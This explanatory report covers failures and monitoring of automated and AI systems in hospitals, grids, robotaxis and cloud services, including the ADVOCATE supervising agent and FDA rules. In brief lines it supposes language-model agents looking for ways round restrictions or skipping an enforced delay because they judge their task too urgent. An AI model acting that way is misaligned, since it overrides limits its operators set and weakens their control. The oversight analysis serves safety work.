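### The Epic sepsis model

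An outside evaluation in 2021 found that a sepsis model already used at hundreds of US hospitals performed poorly. Epic, which makes medical records software, had built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports the results from a large academic medical centre, where the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays. If 7% of stays involved sepsis, the model caught it in about 2.3 of every 100 stays and raised alerts in 18, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

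These figures come from one version at one centre and do not show how later versions perform. They mainly show that wide use doesn't prove a model works, and that each hospital needs its own results.

The definition of sepsis had also changed. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* explains that for years developers trained and tested models, including Epic's, on criteria based on signs of inflammation. In 2016, international guidelines moved to a definition based on failing organs. A patient with an infection, a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organs could count as a case only under the old definition. Models trained on that definition gave erratic results when tested against the new one. A hospital that changes a definition should score the model on the same past cases under both definitions, or it may mistake the effect of the change for a fault in the model.

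The patients can change too. According to ACP Internist, the first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off.

### Diagnostic teams and simulated hospitals

A hospital could divide a diagnosis among several agents, with one taking the patient's history, another reading the scans and a third checking their conclusion. As with monitoring models, the benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same patients, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and their agreement may make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

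El Arab and colleagues describe a test of a single reasoning model on radiology cases, in which correct reasoning sometimes led to a wrong final conclusion. In a multi-agent system, such a model might pass on only its conclusion, and the next agent couldn't see that the reasoning pointed elsewhere. Passing on the reasoning as well would let the next agent compare the two. The test took place before release, so it does not measure how often such errors reach patients.

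A simulated hospital, in which agents play both staff and patients, could test a whole team of agents. Its designer can decide what would happen to each patient with and without treatment, whereas a real record shows only one of these outcomes. The designer could then retrain a model after its warnings had changed treatment and count the patients it wrongly stopped flagging. But simulated patients may be too forthcoming, like the simulated customers described earlier, and make the diagnostic agents look better than they are. A high score therefore only predicts how the agents would perform in real care, and a hospital would still need results from real patients.

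### Claims disputes between agents

Agents working for hospitals and insurers could create a feedback loop over refused claims. Suppose a hospital's staff have time to appeal only 20 of every 100 refused claims. The hospital then gives the job to an agent, which appeals all 100. The insurer's agent receives five times as many appeals and starts asking for more documents before it pays. The hospital's agent sends them, and the insurer's agent asks for more.

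If each exchange leads to another with probability q, the average number of exchanges per appeal is

1 / (1 − q)

which is two when q is 0.5 and ten when q is 0.9. Neither organisation specified ten-round disputes, and neither would find them by replaying old appeals to its own agent. A patient waiting for approval of an operation could wait through all ten rounds.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, but they show a weakness in forecasts of the savings from automating one side of a dispute. Such a forecast might multiply the staff time saved per appeal by last year's number of appeals, even though the number and length of appeals could both change once the other side responds.

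Each organisation can track the number of exchanges per claim, the days until a final decision and the share of refusals that the insurer reverses. They could also agree that a person decides any claim still unresolved after two exchanges. This might encourage an agent to refuse twice and leave the decision to a person, so they should also track how many claims reach the limit.

### Monitoring on the ward

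Some medical outcomes, such as a cancer that a model missed on a scan, take years to appear. Hospitals can get results faster by tracking an outcome that appears sooner. For a sepsis model, a hospital might use a blood culture, which can show an infection within days. But treatment can alter this outcome too, because early antibiotics may stop bacteria from growing in the culture. The hospital should therefore record whether each sample was taken before or after the first dose.

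A hospital that tracks only one measure of accuracy can miss a serious change in a model. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a model's predicted risks became less accurate while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. For example, if a model doubles every patient's predicted risk, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, which depends only on that order. But a patient with a true risk of 12% gets a score of 24% and crosses an alert threshold of 20%. The hospital should therefore also compare predicted rates with actual rates.

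Small patient groups make error rates hard to estimate. If a hospital treats eight dialysis patients with sepsis in a year and the model misses two, the estimated miss rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. Combining data from several hospitals narrows the interval but can hide local faults. One radiology study in El Arab and colleagues' review linked false alarms to the make of scanner, a link that an average across hospitals would obscure.

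Alert fatigue depends on the combined alerts from all the models. Suppose a ward uses 12 models, and each sends a nurse two alerts in a 12-hour shift. Each vendor can correctly say that its model sends few alerts, but the nurse gets one every half hour on average. Someone should count alerts per nurse as well as per model, and be able to remove the least useful alerts.

The better monitoring studies in the review combined several kinds of evidence. One tracked user comments and failures in sending scans to the model. Another looked for cases the model had missed by having consultants give a second opinion and tracking patients who came back. Such work takes staff, and hospitals differ greatly in how much they can do. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 suitable studies among 1,214 search results. Only some covered models in live use, and most of the 18 came from high-income countries.

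### ADVOCATE and supervising agents

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding AI agents to treat people with heart disease, and another agent to monitor those agents. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported the launch of the programme, called ADVOCATE, on 13 January. ARPA-H wants the treatment agents to be able to arrange appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and write or change prescriptions.

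ARPA-H has since chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build agents for patients with heart failure. Stanford University will build the supervising agent, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will plan how health systems can use the technology. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The budget is $62.7 million over four years.

ARPA-H estimates that success would save $28 billion a year in heart failure care, but the system does not yet exist. There is firmer evidence that patients need better treatment. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients received target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes.

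Two of the companies don't let the language model make the final decision. Atman's model talks to patients and reads records, while separate software with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria decides on treatment. Updoc checks every proposed action against rules written by clinicians. This makes decisions easier to repeat and inspect, but the rules still depend on information from the language model. If a patient says "fifteen" milligrams and the model records "fifty", the software will apply its rules to the wrong dose.

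Stanford's supervisor will work in three stages, each using more computing than the one before. It will filter for unusual cases, then apply rules, and finally have an agent investigate in depth and explain its findings. The first stage is the most likely to miss an ordinary-looking dose that is wrong for a particular patient, so a random sample of ordinary cases should go straight to the last stage.

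ARPA-H hopes eventually to extend the approach to all chronic conditions. If several agents then treated one patient, they would be harder to supervise. Suppose a heart agent raises the dose of a drug to protect the heart, and the patient's potassium level goes up. A kidney agent sees the blood test and lowers the dose. Two weeks later, the heart agent finds the dose below target and raises it again. Each decision follows a sound protocol, so a supervisor that examines one recommendation at a time would approve them all. The supervisor would need to follow the patient over time and count how often one agent reverses another. The agents also need a rule for which one decides on a drug that affects both organs.

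The programme has not yet shown that supervision works. According to Hodson, Atman plans a shadow-mode study at one centre before it applies for authorisation. Kaiser plans shadow running and randomised trials, which could measure patient outcomes. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the supervisor's job is to check that agents stay safe and effective after release, so evaluators should also test whether it catches planted errors.

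### Rules on updates and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get advance approval for some changes to an AI medical device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how it will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes within the plan don't need a new application if the device remains safe and effective. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned.

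Vaid and colleagues' result matters for such a plan. Suppose the plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model every three months and release the new version if it catches at least 85% of cases in recent records. Patients whom the old model helped to save from sepsis would appear in those records as patients without it. The new version could pass the test even if it had learned not to flag similar patients. The plan should therefore state how to handle the records of patients whose care changed because of an alert. The plan also covers only one manufacturer's device, so an update that follows it could still make another company's model less accurate.

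Most manufacturers don't use these plans, according to a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The FDA's position on measuring performance in use is less settled. Its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency aims to finalise it within 12 months and to draft guidance on generative AI. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure performance after release. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes monitoring plans that would track changes in the model and its input data and set out how the manufacturer would respond.

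On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after release. The paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An agent that changes prescriptions by itself would rank high on both. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it sets no requirements.

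The FDA is also paying for a national monitoring system. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, will collect 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results will take some time. If the system records which models each hospital runs together, it could reveal interactions that no single manufacturer can see.

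Mirto and colleagues note that the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices after release and document the results. Non-binding official guidance explains how those duties fit with the EU AI Act for devices that use AI.

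## Power, transport and cloud infrastructure

Electricity grids, taxi fleets and cloud platforms depend on large numbers of automatic units that act without human approval for each action. In the four cases below, each unit followed its rules, but the group as a whole failed or could have failed. The solar inverters and car chargers were simple controllers, and the Amazon programs were conventional software. Only the Waymo cars were AI agents, and they were not language-model agents of the kind that handle claims or orders.

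### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent a spike of requests. Staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

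A queue like this grows when

N × r > C

where N is the number of cars on the road, r is the number of requests each car makes per hour, and C is the number staff can answer per hour. Waymo did not publish r or C, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving and staff can answer 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. During the power cut, each car asks once per hour of driving. Staff now receive 1,000 requests an hour, and the queue starts to grow by 400 an hour.

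Waiting cars don't reach more dark traffic lights, so the queue levels off once about 400 cars have stopped. The other 600 then send exactly as many requests as staff can answer, and each request takes 40 minutes to be answered. With a fleet of 500, staff would have kept up. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the backlog.

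The queue may not explain every stopped car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each car as independent.

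During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. For the longer term, it gave every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, halving r would reduce the load to 500 requests an hour, which staff could handle. However, cars then make more decisions without a human check. As with the honking cars, Waymo could make the change quickly because it controls the whole fleet.

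### Solar inverters that switch off together

An inverter connects solar panels to the grid. The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when generators supply more power than consumers use. According to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators in Germany to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This is sensible for one inverter, because switching off reduces the surplus. Solar power was negligible when the rules were introduced, so nobody had much reason to ask what would happen if all the inverters switched off at the same time.

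*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), reports that by 2011 there were enough solar systems that about 9 gigawatts could have shut down at once on a sunny day. The European grid's reserves could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts, so a modest surplus of power could have become a large shortage within moments. Falling frequency posed a similar problem, because other plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would switch off at 49.5 hertz.

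Engineers found the danger before it caused a blackout. The remedy was to stop the inverters from all reacting at the same frequency. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, proposed that some inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, while others switch off at different frequencies. If 9 gigawatts were divided equally among ten switch-off frequencies, each step would remove 0.9 gigawatts. The reserves could cover a loss of that size, and the frequency might stop rising before it reached the later steps.

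FNN expected that changing the settings on about 315,000 solar installations would take roughly three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 each. A technician had to visit most of them because often only much larger systems could be changed remotely. pv magazine (2014) reported that about half of some 400,000 affected systems had the new settings by August 2014. Involving network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers slowed the work.

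### Two programs editing the same records

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable because the record listing its network addresses was empty. A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies work independently so that the service can survive the loss of one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of them interfered, here called A and B:

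1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Enactor B applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. A, relying on its earlier check, replaced B's plan with its own, which was now out of date.
4. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was old, although it was now in use.

This removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the source after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes. But the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, partly because the recovery overloaded other systems. One of these had to reconnect to a very large number of physical servers. Its attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries joined the queue, so it stopped making progress. Staff had no established procedure for this, and eventually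 cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

Each Enactor worked as designed, and one working alone could not have caused the failure. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Engineers usually prevent such faults by repeating the check at the moment of writing and blocking the deletion of any plan in use. During the outage, false health check failures also caused load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, to take healthy servers out of service. AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

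### Car chargers that start at the cheapest hour

Smart chargers delay charging until electricity is cheap, which moves demand away from the evening peak. If they all respond to the same price, they can all start at once. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If 2% of their 7-kilowatt chargers switched on simultaneously, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. According to the report, this would be significantly more severe than the loss of supply in August 2019 that cut off over a million British consumers.

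Britain acted before this happened. Since 30 June 2022, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* have required new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start or change their rate of charging. It must also be possible to raise that maximum remotely to 1,800 seconds. Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply when a charger is providing a balancing service to the grid, which may need an instant response. *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), guidance from the Office for Product Safety & Standards, adds that the delay also helps after a power cut, when many chargers would otherwise restart together.

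Suppose 500,000 chargers respond to the same price. Without a delay, demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 350 megawatts a minute, and power stations have time to respond. With delays of up to 30 minutes, it rises by about 117 megawatts a minute. But if half the owners cancel the delay, demand still jumps by 1.75 gigawatts at once.

The delay also doesn't reduce the eventual total. A car that needs 20 kilowatt-hours charges for nearly three hours, so cars that start ten minutes apart still overlap for most of that time. Sygensys warns that price-driven demand could still climb by several gigawatts very quickly. The Energy Networks Association asks for a new approach as charging demand grows, in *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*

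Total demand matters most on local networks. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) used charging data from 96 British homes to simulate two neighbourhoods. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, a new peak at about one in the morning exceeded the evening peak, and at its highest was 2.4 to 4 times as large. One company scheduled the charging in all 96 homes, so its software may account for part of the effect. A street whose residents use several companies could have a flatter peak.

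Samende and colleagues propose paying charging companies to keep their total demand between 40% and 70% of an allocated capacity. Companies that exceed the allocation could lose some of the payment. The scheme targets total demand and not just when charging starts, but the paper gives no measurements of how much it would lower the peak.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The queue threshold does not depend on how a unit decides to ask for help. If purchasing agents must get a manager's approval for unusual orders, a price shock could make most orders unusual at once. The managers would then face a backlog like Waymo's, even if they had never fallen behind before.

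The Amazon fault can also occur with language-model agents, which may be more prone to it than ordinary software. An agent might spend a minute between reading a shared file and saving a change to it, which gives another agent far more time to edit the file. The remedy for both agents and ordinary software is to have the file system reject a change if the file no longer matches the version that was read.

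Language-model agents are less predictable than simple controllers. German engineers could calculate the 9 gigawatts at risk because every inverter had a known switch-off point. An operator can't tell from a prompt the price at which a language-model agent will abandon a supplier. The operator has to measure it by experiment, and the result may change with the next model. Variation between runs could spread out the agents' reactions, much as a random delay does, but an operator shouldn't count on this because copies of one model can also share preferences. A language-model agent may also look for a way round a restriction, which an inverter can't do.

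AI agents may be easier to repair, because a company that hosts its own agents can change all of them in a day without sending technicians to hundreds of thousands of roofs. But if thousands of companies own the agents, getting them all to make the change could take as long as the repairs did in Germany.

### Simulations and digital copies of a network

A grid simulation calculates the voltages and power flows that result from a given pattern of supply and demand. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular network that takes data from that network. Operators can connect agents to the twin and let them act without risking a real blackout.

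To look for a threshold, Samende and colleagues fed the charging data into a real-time simulation of networks with 120 and 205 homes, then varied the share of homes with electric cars from 10% to 80%. They also tried different transformer sizes, and placed the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random. The threshold was 30% in every configuration, which suggests that the timing of charging mattered more than its location. An operator of AI agents could look for a threshold in the same way, by varying the number of agents and the share that run on one model.

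A digital copy of a system can predict an emergency only if it correctly describes how devices behave in one. A copy of the German grid that treated solar panels as a steady source of power could have matched the meter readings every day and still missed the 50.2-hertz problem. Designers have to include the switch-off rules and keep the number of devices that follow each rule up to date, because a copy with the right rule but the solar capacity of 2005 would also have shown no danger.

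In later tests, engineers can connect a physical controller to the simulated grid, so that it receives simulated measurements and its commands change the simulation. These hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal delays and incompatible settings that a software model of the controller would leave out.

### Shadow operation and replay of disturbances

An AI system can run in shadow mode alongside control-room operators. Testers should compare the timing of its advice and the operators' decisions as well as their content, because advice to reduce a line's load is useless if it arrives 40 seconds after the line has failed.

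Serious disturbances are rare, so a shadow run may contain few. If a control room has four a year on average, a six-month run would include about two, with a 14% chance of none. The system could agree with the operators for thousands of quiet hours without facing a serious disturbance.

Testers can use replay to create more disturbances, but playing back a recorded frequency is not enough. An inverter will switch off when the recording reaches 50.2 hertz, but this will not change the recorded frequency. To see the collapse, the tester has to reproduce the original fault in a simulated grid and let each unit's response change the frequency that all the other units receive.

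Testers should also vary the timing of a replay by delaying each program at different points, especially between reading a shared record and changing it. The Amazon failure required one Enactor to stall between its check and its write while another finished and began deleting plans, so a replay at normal speed would probably not reproduce it. Testers should also rehearse the recovery, as AWS plans to do for the system that got stuck re-establishing contact with its servers.

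### Monitoring frequency, voltage and load

Grid operators monitor several quantities because each reveals a different kind of trouble.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Whether supply and demand balance across the whole connected grid | An overloaded transformer in one neighbourhood |
| Voltage | Local strain, such as a dip when many cars charge on one street | A national shortage that has not yet affected local voltage |
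| Load | How close a line or transformer is to its limit | Devices that could all act together but have not yet done so |

Averages can hide short peaks here too. If a neighbourhood's demand rises by 6 megawatts for five minutes, a meter that reports half-hour averages shows a rise of only 1 megawatt. Local supplies usually have three phases, and electric cars may load one more than the others. Samende and colleagues measured this imbalance as the largest difference between a phase's voltage and the average, as a percentage of that average. For phases at 240, 236 and 226 volts, the average is 234 and the imbalance is 8/234, or 3.4%. As more homes had electric cars, voltage dips and imbalance got worse.

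None of these measurements would have revealed the risk from Germany's inverters, because the frequency could stay normal until the day it reached 50.2 hertz. Adding up the capacity set to switch off at that frequency would have revealed it. An operator of AI agents can similarly count how many agents use the same model version, data feed or scheduled start time, to see where they could all react together, even if they never have.

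### How far AI acts on the grid

In published accounts from 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run electricity grids and does not control the equipment. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (October 2026) reported that power companies use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Uneven results and a lack of audit records hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

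The US Energy Department is funding AI tools to help manage the grid and support its operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, Walton (2026) reported in December in *Machine Learning Curves*. Planning mistakes can be expensive, but engineers have time to find them before anyone builds the connection. There is little public evidence of language-model agents operating switches or power stations by themselves.

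### Guidance from security agencies

The main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because they are not reliable enough and can invent information. It reports that predictive models are typically used close to the machinery and language models in business systems.

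The guidance recommends several precautions:

- Test an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside live use, before putting it into production.
- Define the performance at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.
- Send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it.
- Log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.
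- Keep staff trained to run the equipment manually.

The agencies also want to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But the Waymo case shows that human approval can itself become the bottleneck. A company that follows the agencies' advice should calculate how many approval requests its staff could receive in a regional emergency, and decide what the equipment does while it waits. That decision depends on how long the equipment can wait, which is much longer for a valve that stays safely closed than for a car in a junction.

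The guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns a single AI system and the people responsible for it. It mentions that closer links between automated actions can raise the risk of cascading failures, but a company could follow the listed precautions for each device and still give 300,000 of them the same switch-off point. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries released further advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has a section on structural risks and warns that unexpected behaviour in one component can spread to others.

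### When a delay or a limit works better than a monitor

On a grid, an alarm may leave only a few seconds for a response. When demand exceeds supply by ΔP, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the total capacity of the spinning generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored motion could supply that capacity. Suppose S is 300 gigawatts, H is 5 seconds and the shortage is 6 gigawatts, which is what remains if 9 gigawatts disappear and reserves cover 3. The frequency falls by 0.1 hertz a second. If nothing slows the fall, it drops from 50.2 to 49.5 hertz in seven seconds, too fast for a person to read an alarm and choose a response.

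A random delay prevents the jump in demand without anyone having to detect it. Each charger needs only a clock and a random number, so the method works even when the chargers come from rival companies that share no data. It produces no false alarms, and it delays charging by an average of five minutes for a car that will probably be parked all night. Monitoring would require someone to collect data from all the chargers, recognise the pattern and have the power to stop them.

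A delay works only when the harm comes from acting at the same moment and the task can wait. It would not have helped Waymo much, because requests exceeded the staff's capacity for far longer than a car can stand in a junction. A hard limit suits that problem better. In the example, allowing no more than 600 cars on the road during a power cut would have kept requests within that capacity. The limit would also mean fewer rides, including for people who may need one urgently.

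Software outside the agent should enforce both measures. A language-model agent told to wait a random number of seconds might favour certain numbers, just as single agents in the letter experiments strongly preferred A, and thousands of copies could then still start together. A conventional random-number generator avoids this. Enforcing the delay externally also prevents an agent from skipping it because it judges its own task too urgent to wait.

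Delays and limits still need monitoring over time because the conditions they were set for can change. A ten-minute delay that is long enough for half a million chargers may be too short for five million, and a limit based on 20 remote staff is wrong if only ten are on duty. Operators need to track the number of units, how many owners have cancelled the delay and how often the limit stops useful work, then adjust the settings.
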